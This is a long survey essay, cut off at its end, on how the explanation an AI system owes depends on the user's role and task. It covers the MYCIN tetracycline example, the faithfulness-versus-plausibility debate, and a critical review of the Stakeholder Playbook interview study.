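# How the explanation an AI system owes depends on the user's role, the system and the task

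## Why an explanation depends on who asks and what for

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the workings and outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Its problems go back to the expert systems of the 1970s, which reached conclusions by applying if-then rules that engineers had collected from human specialists. Engineers could at least read those rules, whereas a modern neural network has no written steps, only a very large number of numerical parameters adjusted during training. Even its developers often cannot tell why a given input led to a given output. Researchers have responded with heat maps over images, rankings of the factors that weighed most in a decision, similar past cases and written justifications.

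Whether an account of a system explains anything depends on who receives it. Suppose a hospital buys a program that raises an alarm when a patient may be getting worse. The nurse who answers the alarm, the official who approved the purchase and the instructor who trains the night shift may all ask how it works, and one answer is unlikely to serve them all. They differ in *role*, which is what a person is responsible for at a given moment; one person may hold several roles in a day. They may therefore also differ in *explanation need*, which is what a person must understand to do a task or exercise a right. The broader term *stakeholder* covers anyone with an interest in the system, including people who never use it, such as the patient.

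### Explanation as an interaction

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) states this view most plainly. The paper is about how to measure whether a system's explanation of itself works, and it starts from the claim that being an explanation "is not a property of statements, it is an interaction". Whether the same words explain something depends on what the person needs, what she already knows and, above all, what she is trying to do. A page about training data and error rates can therefore explain a system to one reader but not to another.

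In its modest sense, "interaction" means that a text explains only in relation to a reader and a purpose, so a well-chosen leaflet could qualify. Other researchers mean an actual exchange. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, a review of work on expert systems, described an explanation as something that user and system negotiate through dialogue. Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation as a Social Practice*, hold that explainer and recipient build the understanding together, and that even what needs explaining changes as they talk, because filling one gap in understanding reveals another. They object to the ideal of a complete, accurate description because it treats recipients as interchangeable. In their account, the system must keep track of what the person has understood so far, and they found hardly any existing framework that could account for this.

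Hoffman and colleagues listed ten questions that can lead someone to seek an explanation and matched each with the goal behind it, to show how goals shape questions.

| Question | Goal behind it |
|---|---|
| How do I use it? | Getting the main task done |
| How does it work? | The satisfaction of understanding the system in general |
| What did it just do? | The satisfaction of understanding how it made one decision |
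| What does it achieve? | Knowing the system's functions and uses |
| What will it do next? | Trust, based on being able to observe and predict the system |
| How much effort will this take? | Feeling effective at the main task |
| What do I do if it gets it wrong? | Avoiding mistakes |
| How do I avoid the failure modes? | Limiting errors |
| What would it have done if x were different? | Settling one's curiosity about the system |
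| Why didn't it do z? | Settling one's curiosity about a single decision |

The question "How does it work?" calls for a *global explanation* of the system in general, while "What did it just do?" calls for a *local explanation* of why it produced one particular output. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) observed in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* that recent research leans towards local explanations, and that most proposed systems give everybody the same generic explanation. In work they cite by Alam (2020), local justifications raised people's satisfaction with decisions at the time, while global explanations affected their final judgement of how well they understood, so neither kind seems able to replace the other.

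Questions about failure require yet another kind of explanation. A nurse who wants to avoid the alarm's failure modes needs to know which patients the program handles badly. Even a perfect account of why the alarm rang at three in the morning gives her little help with that.

The table has gaps. It assigns its goals to a generic "user/learner" and doesn't distinguish users by job. Four of the ten goals are feelings, and no row covers contesting a decision or signing off a purchase. Hoffman and colleagues drew the questions from earlier literature, so the table lists what people might ask but doesn't establish what a trainer or a nurse does ask.

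The interaction claim led them to distinguish two ways of evaluating explanations. *Goodness* is a judgement of an explanation on its own, by criteria such as clarity and precision. Independent researchers can judge this with a checklist before any user has seen the text. *Satisfaction* is the degree to which users feel they understand the system, and only people who have worked with it can report that. A clear and precise text can do well on the checklist and still leave its reader confused.

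Hoffman and colleagues wrote a questionnaire to measure satisfaction with an explanation, including whether it has enough detail, is useful to the reader's goals and helps the reader judge when to trust the system. Eight students and junior researchers used it to rate good and deliberately bad explanations of topics such as cruise control and hurricane forecasting. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, but with so few raters the difference was only marginally significant. The raters also didn't have to use what was explained for a task, so the result helps show whether the questionnaire can be used to distinguish good explanations from bad ones, but it reveals very little about differences between users.

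Satisfaction is also a feeling, and feelings of understanding can mislead. Mueller and colleagues point to the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand complex systems. Because of it, more explanatory material may raise trust without adding understanding. Hoffman and colleagues therefore want researchers to also measure the user's *mental model*, her understanding of how the system works and what it will do. They hypothesize that initial instruction gives the user a first mental model, that experience, including any explanations the system offers, refines it, and that a better model leads to better performance and the level of trust the system deserves.

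### Judging an explanation by its purpose

The idea that what makes an explanation good depends on its purpose predates the current dominance of neural networks. *Goal-based Explanation Evaluation* (Leake, 1991) discusses programs that read news stories and judged explanations of surprising events. Most AI theories of the time ranked explanations by how likely they were to be valid. Leake's counterexample was a company whose bad management and high local taxes were each enough to bankrupt it, so both explanations are valid. The tax explanation is more useful to a local politician who wants to prevent another bankruptcy, because politicians can change taxes but not managers. The management explanation is more useful to a shareholder in another company in a low-tax state.

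Leake argued that real events are too complicated for an explanation to give everybody all the causes. The bankruptcy also depended on competing products, consumer demand, the company's cash reserves, the bankruptcy laws and countless other things, so a usable explanation has to pick a few factors.

Leake then considered nine purposes for explaining a single case, in which a firm is rumoured to be about to lay off a fifth of its workforce a week after its managers promised no layoffs. A worker who wants warning next time needs a cause she can watch, such as the falling share price. A worker who still has her job wants a cause that workers can change, such as the absence of a union. The manager who ordered the layoffs wants to deflect blame, so he prefers an explanation that focuses on the outside expert who advised him. Each of Leake's sample explanations was sufficient only for its own purpose.

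Leake's program, ACCEPTER, turned the idea into checks. To repair a faulty device, for instance, a person needs to know a cause that is still in effect, that she can fix, and that is unusual compared with the device's normal state. ACCEPTER accepted an explanation for that purpose if it found a cause with those features. A human user specified the purpose, so the program didn't have to infer it. Its stories were about events such as the Challenger disaster and the deaths of celebrities, but the argument extends fairly easily to AI systems. An AI system's output also has many causes (the input, the training data, a threshold that somebody chose), and people who ask for an explanation want to hear about only some of them.

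### The tetracycline rule

MYCIN, an expert system that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise physicians on treating infections, could answer questions about its reasoning. William Clancey joined the project in January 1975 and was soon puzzled by one of its simplest rules, a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. Clancey (1993) recalled in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that he understood every word of the rule but could not see why it was correct.

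Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited reprint of his 1983 article on MYCIN, quotes the rule: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." He then sets out what lies behind it:

1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug settles in the child's growing bones, a process with the name chelation.
3. The teeth discolour, and because these are permanent teeth the damage has social consequences.
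4. Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change in the body.
5. So the physician should not give the drug.

The technical-report version, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, gives the same age and chain. Clancey puts the age at seven only in his 1993 recollection. MYCIN contained only the first and last lines of the chain.

MYCIN's explanations consisted entirely of rules and goals. When the program requested a fact about the patient, the physician could type WHY, and the program would print the rule that needed that fact, including what the rule would conclude. Typing WHY again moved one step up the chain of reasoning. After the consultation, the physician could also ask how the program had reached a conclusion and get back the rules it had used. These explanations are a trace, a record of the rules that fired. For tetracycline, the trace gives the rule but not the reason for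 it.

That is often sufficient for the prescribing physician. Clancey reports that physicians who follow such rules very often cannot say why they are correct. They seldom have to, since the steps between a rule's condition and its conclusion stay the same from patient to patient. But they may need to know the reason when a patient is unusual. A physician who knows that the rule protects teeth can see that a severe infection may kill the child while tetracycline will not, and may deliberately break the rule. So the explanation a physician needs can change with the case even when the role stays the same.

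MYCIN's explanations served students less well. Clancey (1979) built GUIDON, a tutoring program, to teach with MYCIN, and the team was surprised at how little the explanations helped medical students. A student has to remember a rule and solve similar problems on her own, so the reason behind it must connect with something she already knows. Clancey argued that the right depth for that reason depends on the learner's purpose and prior knowledge. The chain of reasons for the tetracycline rule could continue into the theory of chemical bonds, but most readers are satisfied when it reaches discoloured teeth, because they already know why those are unwelcome.

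A student also has to learn in what order to consider things, and the trace taught almost nothing about that. MYCIN tried the rules bearing on a goal in the order in which people had entered them, so a truthful answer to "why did you ask about that first?" was often that the rule had a lower number.

Looking back in 1993, Clancey wished he had begun by showing students some cases that MYCIN handled well, then challenging them to find cases in the clinic where it failed and to explain why. This is an exercise in *self-explanation*, which means working out for oneself how a system behaves by trying it, comparing cases and asking others.

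The trace was most useful to the engineer, but only for part of her work. An engineer looking for a bug already knows the rules, so a list of the ones that fired can show her where the reasoning went wrong. Gilbert thought such traces helped with this but were of limited value to the typical user, who would also need the rules. Changing a rule is harder than debugging it. To decide whether eight is the right cut-off, an engineer has to know that the number relates to growing bones and permanent teeth, which the trace doesn't include.

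The team that rebuilt MYCIN's rules as a new system, NEOMYCIN, spent many hours with the original rule authors to find out what individual clauses were for. The team had an *access requirement*, which is a need to reach people, cases or the system itself rather than a need for a prepared explanation.

Clancey reached these conclusions by analysing his own project's rules. He did not run a trial that gave physicians, students and engineers different explanations, so his claims about their needs are informed judgement. But what MYCIN stored and left out is a matter of fact, and it is enough to show that an accurate record of a program's reasoning can fail to answer a person's legitimate question.

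### Faithfulness as the rival standard

A critic could object that an explanation must first be true to the system, whoever reads it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues this for programs that process language. It calls an explanation *faithful* if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, a developer can train one component to write fluent reasons for another component's decisions, with no guarantee that the reasons match how those decisions were made. In the paper's worst case, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a convincing but unfaithful explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

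Jacovi and Goldberg conclude, contrary to the practice of user testing, that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness. A person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Testers can probe the model instead. If a heat map marks certain words as decisive, for example, they can delete those words and see whether the output changes.

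Even if users make better decisions with an explanation than without one, that doesn't prove the explanation accurately describes the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they rely on the correct outputs more and make better decisions. Yet the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

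The imaginary heat map succeeds by the standard of the user's task but is worthless by the standard of faithfulness. MYCIN's trace is an exact record of what the program did, but a poor lesson. The chain about bones and teeth explains why the rule is right, but MYCIN computed nothing about bones or teeth, so it would be false to present the chain as the program's own reasoning. Clancey even defends a mnemonic about bacteria "eating" glucose, which helps students remember a sign of bacterial meningitis although biological research has discredited it.

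Judging explanations by their purpose has a weakness, which an example in Leake's own article illustrates. He retells a film scene in which a used car dies during a test drive and the salesman tells the buyer that he must have put expensive petrol in it by mistake. This explanation serves the salesman's goal well. A company that wants customers to accept its automated decisions has a similar incentive. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), plausibility is best seen as an incentive of the explainer, and pursuing it in AI explanations is an ethical issue. The interaction claim therefore needs to specify that the goals that count are those of the person who needs to understand.

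Faithfulness alone is not a sufficient standard either. Jacovi and Goldberg concede that any explanation approximates the model and so loses some information. They ask for a graded measure that would let researchers call a method "sufficiently faithful to be useful in practice". How faithful a method must be depends on who uses the explanation and for what. A judge who treats the explanation as the model's reasons needs a very high degree of faithfulness. A student learning why doctors do not give young children tetracycline needs a medically sound explanation, which does not have to show how the program works internally as long as nobody tells her that it does.

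According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still test faithfulness through indirect proxies whose results can vary across tasks and models. It seems most reasonable to let faithfulness limit what an explanation may claim about the system, and to let the reader's goal determine which true claims it includes.

### Lists of stakeholders

A designer who accepts this has to find out what the readers' goals are. The usual shortcut is to list stakeholder groups. *TED* (Hind et al., 2018), a paper on teaching AI systems to explain their decisions, lists four. Decision makers, such as physicians and loan officers, want reasons to be confident in a recommendation, and perhaps some insight they can use in later decisions. Affected users are the patients and loan applicants whom the decisions affect. Regulators want to know that decisions are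 safe and fair, and builders want to know whether the system is working and how to improve it.

A widely used 2021 paper by Langer and seven co-authors sorts people into five classes, which *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) lists as users, developers, affected parties, deployers (organisations that put a system to work) and regulators. Preece and colleagues, in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018), divide people into developers, theorists, ethicists and users, and allow the groups to overlap. For example, a criminologist who builds a predictive tool, uses it in her research and worries about its effects on society belongs to three of the four groups.

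Such lists help developers remember people like the refused applicant. They also show where the needs of different groups conflict. According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), regulators and auditors may want a formality that gets in the way of the simplicity end-users look for or the efficiency developers want. But knowing which group a person belongs to gives only a rough idea of what they need, as the physician with the dangerously ill child shows. Most lists sort people by their role in an organisation, their experience of machine learning or both, according to *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021). A later proposal is to record what people know separately from what they are trying to do.

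Most of the lists also seem to have been written without consulting the people on them. Hind and colleagues present theirs as motivation for a technique. The abstract of the paper by Langer and co-authors describes a discussion of the main classes of stakeholders and a review of what they want. *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (2020) ends with a call for research into the needs of different stakeholders, beyond the usual two of developer and user.

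One exception is *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (2021), a case study of a health-care project on X-rays and COVID-19. Its four groups (the development team, subject matter experts, decision makers and "the audience") come from concerns in that project. Another is the *Stakeholder Playbook*, which draws on answers from eighteen professionals.

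## Eighteen professionals and the Stakeholder Playbook

The *Stakeholder Playbook* is a table that lists, for nine kinds of work, what people want to understand about an AI system and whom or what they want to be able to consult. Robert Hoffman, Shane Mueller and colleagues compiled it from interviews with eighteen professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems (*Explainable AI*, 2023). Hoffman and Mueller had earlier argued that explanation is an interaction. They now wanted evidence about who needs which explanations, because most published lists of stakeholders were speculative. Hoffman, Klein and colleagues had released the main findings in a 2021 preprint, *The Stakeholder Playbook for Explaining AI Systems*.

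### The interviews

The researchers recruited sixteen men and two women through their own professional contacts and did not pay them. All eighteen were mid-career or senior and held postgraduate degrees. They included former military personnel, government scientists, scientists in private companies and independent consultants. Five had worked with command-and-control systems, and others with tactical radios, drone control or software for intelligence analysis. A few came from more distant fields. P1 (participants are numbered P1 to P18) supports lawyers and regulators and knew AI from dictation software and spam filters. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded the research.

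Hoffman conducted the interviews, which lasted between 15 and 50 minutes and averaged 23. He had seven prepared questions:

1. Does your organisation use AI systems?
2. Do you rely on one in your own job?
3. What explanation of its workings did you receive?
4. Would you like to learn more about the workings of AI systems, so that you can use them better?
5. What do you feel you need to know about an AI system?
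6. What do you need to know to exercise your responsibilities properly?
7. Can you describe an experience in which more knowledge would have helped?

When a participant mentioned a particular case, the interviewer asked for details. He also adapted some questions to the participant's role. In question 6, for example, he asked lawyers about legal issues with AI, and asked program managers what they needed to know to buy systems or manage their development. Some differences between roles in the Playbook may therefore come from differences in the questions.

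The consent form also told participants that people sometimes call AI systems black boxes, mentioned trust, and stated the aim of tailoring explanations to each person's role. Seventeen of the eighteen then talked about trust, which Hoffman and colleagues find unsurprising given those instructions.

The researchers then identified five recurring themes in the transcripts: what people want to make sense of, the difficulty of explaining a system to oneself, the difficulty of explaining it to others, trust and reliance, and problems of design and procurement.

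### What the Playbook lists

The Playbook sorts its entries into desirements, access requirements and cautions. A *desirement* is a capability that a worker wishes for and believes would improve the work. Hoffman and colleagues avoid the word "requirement" for these because an engineer cannot build anything directly from a wish to "look under the hood". Access requirements include the NEOMYCIN team's need to consult the rule authors. Cautions are warnings to whoever designs the explanation. The entries are condensed below.

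| Role | Desirements | Access requirements | Cautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Biases, assumptions and limits; the features the system relies on; a look "under the hood"; enough understanding to explain the system and its benefits to clients | Trusted engineers and mathematicians; experienced practitioners; brief background on the technology | None |
| Procurement officer | How the system works and processes data; training data and their quality; biases and limits; fit with the data in actual use; confidence on the particular question | Trusted engineers, practitioners and vendors; technical details for leads with the background | None |
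| Program manager or team lead | How the system works; assumptions about its data; strengths, weaknesses and limits; integration with other systems | Trusted engineers, practitioners and vendors; discussions between developers and management | Some need the details of the algorithms |
| Developer | The point at which more data stop being worth their cost | Representative use cases; a chance to change inputs and see outputs | None |
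| System integrator | Detailed technical explanation | Trusted software developers | None |
| Trainer | Many edge cases; enough understanding to explain the system to trainees and to help users see when an edge is near | None | None |
| System evaluator | How inputs relate to outputs; trade-offs in operation; help with designing tests; definitions of performance measures | The designer; developers, when something bizarre happens; experienced users; feedback from prospective users | Not all need technical detail |
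| Policy maker | A satisfying and accurate global explanation; demonstrations on varied inputs and edge cases; biases and weaknesses | None | None |
| End-user | Accurate global and local explanations; data inputs; costs and benefits of rival tools; a middle level of detail; help with troubleshooting; displays of the data | Trusted developers and engineers; freedom to "poke around" | Some don't care how it works; many want better explanations; explaining must continue as data and conditions change |

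The rows overlap a good deal. Five of the nine include the system's limits, weaknesses or edge cases, and six include access to trusted engineers, developers or designers. The entries that distinguish one role from another mostly concern what the person has to do next. A lawyer has to answer a client, an evaluator has to design a test, and an end-user has to choose between tools.

Some entries are harder to understand. The trainer's row has no access requirement, although a trainer has to answer other people's questions and would seem to need access to an engineer more than most. The lawyer's row includes examining how the system works internally, yet elsewhere in the article Hoffman and colleagues place lawyers closer to end-users than to developers, because one participant described them as content to leave part of the system a black box. The playbook also has no row for regulators or for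 the people affected by a system's decisions, such as patients or refused applicants.

The *Stakeholder Playbook*, a short page in the explainable AI toolkit XAITK, gives developers the same three-part table but calls the desirements "Explanation Requirements". That label suggests more certainty than the interviews can support. Hoffman and colleagues offer the table as prompts from which developers can pick what matters for a given application, and don't expect them to satisfy every entry for every system.

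### Role clusters

Hoffman and colleagues expected different stakeholders to need different explanations, but found this to be true "only to a limited extent". People in different roles often wanted the same thing explained in the same way, and the researchers call these overlaps *role clusters*. For instance, lawyers and contracting professionals may need similar explanations, and may both struggle because they know little computer science. End-users and policy analysts may both need to understand edge cases.

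A lawyer and a contracting officer plausibly want similar explanations because both have to answer for a system they did not build. If so, their shared purpose explains the overlap better than their job titles do. That fits the idea that explanation needs follow work goals, and it counts against having one explanation for each profession.

People also move between roles. According to the article's description of the sample, all but two participants had experience in more than one role, though a later passage lists at least two "hats" for every participant. Four described themselves as end-users although their main job at the time was something else, so an entry in the end-user row may come from a developer recalling an earlier job. The 2021 preprint calls the concept of a stakeholder misleading and recommends that designers refer to roles instead of sorting people into single categories.

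The evidence for particular clusters is difficult to check. The researchers put the supporting quotations in a supplement available on request, and the article gives only a few examples of clusters, without saying how many people's comments each was based on.

### How many wanted an explanation

Only three participants (P9, P11 and P15) said outright they wanted explanations of how the AI works. Four (P2, P5, P8 and P10) said they did not care or did not need to know. Hoffman and colleagues had expected everyone to want explanations, and better ones than they usually got. They point out that many explainable AI systems keep an explanation window permanently open, on the assumption that users always want one.

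Other counts suggest more interest in technical detail. According to the article, eleven of the eighteen professionals described circumstances in which they or others need to drill down into a system's technical details, though it lists only ten participant numbers. Because of the words "or others", the figure can't be read as eleven people who wanted technical explanations for themselves. P12 is on the list but also reported never having felt a need to understand an algorithm in detail. P12 and P18 are also among four participants who said that they or others do not need such detail.

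The study's best-known finding is that only about half of the participants wanted explanations, but the wording of this finding varies. In the preprint, about half said they *always* needed *better* explanations. In the abstract of the 2023 article, about half said they always wanted explanations or even needed better ones. In the article's closing discussion, half had expressed an interest in receiving explanations, and the rest were indifferent or uninterested. A person who wants an explanation only when something goes wrong would be included in the half described in the closing discussion, but not in the half described in the preprint.

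None of these versions matches the three who said so outright, and the article doesn't list the participants who make up the half. The closest match is the answers to the seventh question, about experiences in which more knowledge would have helped. Nine participants seem to have answered yes, counting P8's lukewarm "probably". But the article attributes one of those answers to a P19, although the study had only eighteen participants, and wishing one had known more is different from wanting an explanation. It seems safest to say that interest varied widely, without giving an exact fraction.

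Hoffman and colleagues argue that people want understanding, and that a prepared text is only one way to get it. All participants spoke of needing knowledge, but few asked for more explanations of the kind they already received. They add that people differ in their abilities, immediate goals and roles, and in cognitive style, with some preferring to start experimenting with a system right away.

This is believable, but loose enough to fit almost any result. Asking for an explanation can be taken as evidence that people need to understand, and declining one as evidence that they prefer other routes to understanding. Cognitive style is also a trait of the person, not the role, so the more of the variation it explains, the less the role can predict.

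Participants were more interested in data than in algorithms. About two-thirds of them (eleven in one of the article's lists, twelve in the other) wanted to know about the data the system uses, or to see how its outputs change across more scenarios. They asked what data the developers had trained the system on, what biases those data contained and whether the data resembled the situation at hand. They reasoned that if a system has the wrong data, its outputs don't deserve trust, however good its algorithm is.

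P17, who worked on cyber defence and intelligence analysis, described sensor data that have gaps or are skewed after initial processing. Someone who knows what the data look like may be able to tune the sensors or add labels that give context. Users can rarely change an algorithm but can sometimes change its inputs, so they can often act on what they know about the data. Leake likewise argued for offering a politician the tax explanation of a bankruptcy because the politician can act on it.

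Participants also spoke more about how systems work in general than about why a system made one decision, and P17 wanted only global explanations. Hoffman and colleagues contrast this with the research field's focus on local explanations. But two of their seven questions asked how systems work and none asked about a single output, which may partly explain the difference. Participants also did not always separate the two kinds of explanation. P10, a developer, said he could accept a general explanation once he had seen enough specific examples. An edge case also connects the two, because it is a single case that shows where a general explanation no longer holds.

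### Why people went to the developers

Hoffman and colleagues contrast their findings with what they call the "spoon feeding" model of explanation, in which the system generates an explanation, the user receives and understands it, and performance improves. They consider this model incomplete because it leaves out self-explanation. The participants' stories about self-explanation tend to follow a sequence, and the argument for access to people depends on that sequence.

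The sequence starts with a prepared explanation that doesn't help. Five participants (P6, P9, P11, P13 and P15) complained that the explanations they were given were always either too shallow or too detailed. P6, a data analyst who had worked with predictive models for intelligence analysis, had seen some that named only a few input variables and others that went "way down into the weeds". Neither kind was much use to someone who then had to present the answer to a commander.

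So people tried the system themselves. P6 would change one input at a time and watch what happened to the output, a crude form of sensitivity analysis. P6 sometimes also did the analysis independently and compared the two answers. If the system still made no sense, P6 didn't use it. Hoffman and colleagues report that half of the participants described themselves or others as motivated to work out explanations actively, although they list only eight of the 18.

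Trial and error shows users what a system does with the inputs they think to try, but it may not reveal which data the developers left out or why they set a threshold where they did. To learn that, users have to ask someone who knows. Twelve participants mentioned reaching out to developers, other users or sources such as social networks and YouTube. P4 could go to the engineers when necessary. P17 had to find people through professional networks because nobody had offered an explanation. P6 bypassed the salesmen, sat next to the developers and found that friendly relations made it easier to ask "a lot of dumb questions", go slowly and look at examples together.

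Developers can gain from these contacts too. P11, an intelligence analyst, wanted demonstrations on a wider range of inputs than the developers had shown, and P11's group often ended up running that wider range for the developers in simulated exercises. P14, who evaluated the usability of systems, needed to know how a system worked in order to design a test that would get useful feedback from operators.

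These stories are good evidence that an exchange can succeed where a document has failed. It is less clear whether people need an exchange or would have been satisfied with a better document. P6 also praised a stranger's YouTube video for explaining a complicated modelling topic better than anyone else ever had. In that case, a well-made prepared explanation was enough, without any access to an engineer.

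The case for self-explanation is similarly ambiguous. Hoffman and colleagues cite earlier research on learning to claim that people work things out for themselves even when they receive good explanations. But the interviews mostly show people exploring because the explanations were bad. Clearer explanations might reduce that kind of exploration, and the study had no comparison that could show whether they do.

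### Trusted vendors and vendors who overpromise

The Playbook lists access to "trusted vendors", meaning vendors who do not "dumb things down", as a requirement for procurement officers and program managers. But much of what participants said about vendors was critical. P6 had dealt with contractors who promised "the world" and sometimes delivered tools that did nothing useful. P11 remembered companies pushing AI while nobody wanted to hear about its limitations or its brittleness, meaning its tendency to fail in unfamiliar conditions.

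The complaints help explain the wish. A buyer usually can't inspect a system the way its maker can, and so depends on what the maker chooses to disclose. P16, who worked in knowledge management, thought it came down to how much faith one has in the person who provides the system. According to Hoffman and colleagues, trust in a vendor can override the need to explore the system, and distrust can override what adopters think of the AI's reliability.

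People can rely on this kind of trust instead of an explanation, but it doesn't help them understand the system. P7 never fully understood one system but worked with it long enough to trust it. That trust was at least based on experience, which a buyer doesn't have before the purchase. P16 would start with trust for something simple like data analysis, but not where lives are at stake.

Hoffman and colleagues also advise vendors to instil confidence in prospective buyers and users even if the vendors cannot explain how the system works. This is the weakest advice in the article, because a vendor who overpromises also instils confidence, and the Playbook contains no test for telling such a vendor from an honest one. A buyer could draw a test from its entries, though, by asking for the training data's known gaps, the edge cases and a conversation with an engineer, and treating a refusal as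 a bad sign.

### What trainers must know

Hoffman and colleagues report that trainers need to understand a system better than they would for their own use, because they have to explain it to other people. Trainers therefore want a rich collection of cases that represent the conditions in which trainees will work. They also have to prepare users to troubleshoot and maintain the system, and to sense how quickly a given scenario will lead them into a "gray area" where the system becomes unreliable.

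In its best-known form, the claim is that trainers must be able to teach "how it fails" and "how it misleads" as well as how it works. The preprint applied this to stakeholders in general, while the 2023 article has a separate heading for trainers. The article doesn't define the difference between failing and misleading, but its one example, machine translation, helps show it. Translation programs have trouble with idioms and colloquial phrases. If a program returns no translation, the user can see that it failed, but if it translates an idiom word for word, it may produce a fluent sentence that the reader believes. A user who knows that idioms cause trouble can check those sentences first.

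A trainer also has to teach users to recognise an edge case before they reach it. Hoffman and colleagues want explainable systems to help by giving advance warning that the work is approaching one. This is demanding because a system would need some measure of how far its current situation is from the conditions it handles well, which an explanation of its last decision doesn't provide.

The evidence for all this is thin. The article supports it with only one quotation, from P7, whose listed work covers system integration, AI policy and human-machine teaming. P7 said that policy makers, lawyers and users would all want to know where the edge cases are, especially if a scenario brings users to them quickly. P7 does not mention trainers in the quoted passage.

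The article's table of participants' previous and current roles lists no trainer either. P9 had experience with simulation-based training systems, but developing those is different from teaching people to use an AI. Hoffman and colleagues note that a developer may also serve as a trainer, so some participants may have trained users without listing that role. Still, the main text identifies no one speaking from experience as a trainer, so the trainer's row is best read as what experienced colleagues think a trainer needs.

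The reasoning is plausible, because trainees ask about cases that the trainer did not plan for, and an explanation of how the system normally works won't answer their questions. Interviews cannot establish whether teaching people about failures improves their work, but later experiments with pathologists and other users tested this directly.

### What eighteen interviews can support

Hoffman and colleagues call the Playbook a "first pass" and ask for more interviewees from every role. They defend the small sample by saying that the participants were experienced, held advanced degrees and took part in in-depth discussions instead of filling in questionnaires. The participants were experienced, but the interviews were short for in-depth discussions. They averaged 23 minutes, while the article mentions how many questions fit into "about an hour".

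One of the study's surprising findings is that stakeholders can be quite interested in technical "deep dives" and often know enough computer science to manage them. This is less surprising given the participants' advanced degrees and the many developers and evaluators among them, and it is little evidence about a nurse or a loan officer who has never written a program.

Thirteen participants also described what other people needed to understand, and such remarks were more common than statements about participants' own needs. Some of these remarks were informed. P14, for example, had seen that users who understand a networking system find it easier to troubleshoot. But four participants also said that some other stakeholder did not need their own explanation, and the study did not include those users, so they had no chance to agree or object.

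More fundamentally, a desirement is a stated wish. The researchers did not watch anyone use a system or test whether the explanations participants asked for improved decisions. People may ask for things that don't help them, and they may not ask for things that would, particularly if they have never seen a good example.

The researchers acknowledge that the themes depended on their judgement. They expect that other trained analysts would largely agree with them, but the article doesn't report having a second group sort the same statements independently. Errors in the participant labels also reduce confidence in the finer counts. The article refers to a nonexistent P19 and attributes one quotation about operator feedback to P17 in one place and to P14 in another.

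Two other studies give the broad findings some support. Hoffman and colleagues cite a focus group of twelve professionals that Hepenstal and McNeish ran in 2020, in which participants also raised the data, the AI's limitations and the need for appropriate trust. Liao and two co-authors interviewed twenty user-experience professionals the same year and found similar concerns. These were again small groups of professionals, so they support the list of topics more than the division of topics among roles.

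The interviews also took place before general-purpose chatbots became common at work, since the preprint appeared in November 2021. They therefore don't show whether people would now take some of their "dumb questions" to a chatbot instead of a developer, or whether its answers would deserve the same trust.

### Contact links and the cognitive tutorial

Hoffman and colleagues think that organisations could implement most of the access requirements directly, as policy:

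- Developers would have to involve experienced practitioners while they build the system, for instance by asking end-users to comment on the explanations in a prototype.
- The delivered system would have to include links through which end-users can send questions to developers or software engineers. Users could name the developers they trust, and answers would have to come quickly enough to help someone who has just seen the system do something odd.
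- The instructional material would have to include a short account of how the system works and of its particular architecture.

The contact link is the most direct response to the interviews and probably the hardest to sustain. P6, who benefited greatly from sitting beside developers, added that this is not realistic in many cases. A system with thousands of users would need paid staff to answer their questions for as long as it is in use. Hoffman and colleagues do not estimate what this would cost, and they leave it to management to decide whether adopters, end-users and trainers will have access to engineers or be left on their own.

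For the desirements they recommend a *cognitive tutorial*, which ShadowBox's *AIQ* (2021), an account of tools that Gary Klein's team was exploring, describes as an up-front tutorial meant to give users a better mental model of an AI system. The idea goes back to Mueller and Klein (2011), in *Improving Users' Mental Models of Intelligent Software Tools*, who illustrated it with a tutorial for a piece of causal-analysis software. They designed it for end-users, and the 2023 article extends it to other roles. Each person would choose the modules that answer his or her own questions. The material would include:

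- a description of the data that developers used to train the system
- an account of how the system represents its problem and of its algorithms
- interviews with developers and trainers about incidents in which the system was "stretched"
- interviews with adopters about usability and performance
- users' notes on troubleshooting

Exercises distinguish a cognitive tutorial from a manual. In one type, the learner reads a scenario and chooses between alternative solutions. In another, the learner has to find an error or misinterpretation in a scenario. A learner may also draw up a plan and compare it with an expert's. In what Hoffman and colleagues call the "back door" approach, the learner has to use the system to answer a question about how it operates. Clancey wished he had given medical students a similar exercise, sending them to look for cases in which MYCIN failed. Hoffman and colleagues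 thank him for his contributions to the conceptual foundations of explainable AI.

A cognitive tutorial is a compromise between a prepared explanation and access to people. It records what developers, trainers and experienced users know, so newcomers can learn from them without interrupting their work. Its exercises also require some of the self-explanation that participants described. But it can't answer questions that nobody foresaw, and it goes out of date when the system or its data change. Hoffman and colleagues insist that explaining is never a "one-off", so someone would have to keep the tutorial current.

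They did not test such a tutorial in the 2023 study. *Explicit Rule Learning* does so for one version of the method. It contrasts the method with training by examples alone, which may not carry over to unfamiliar cases. Learners receive examples along with general rules about the system that they can put into words. The aim is for them to recognise the conditions under which the system's output might change and to apply what they have learned to new cases.

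## Later studies in finance, truck making and clinics

The *Stakeholder Playbook* drew on eighteen professionals who came from many employers and talked about many systems, so it is hard to separate the effect of a person's role from the effect of the workplace. Later researchers asked similar questions within a single industry, company or clinic. Some also watched people work, and their observations cast doubt on how much researchers can learn by asking people questions.

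### What finance staff put first

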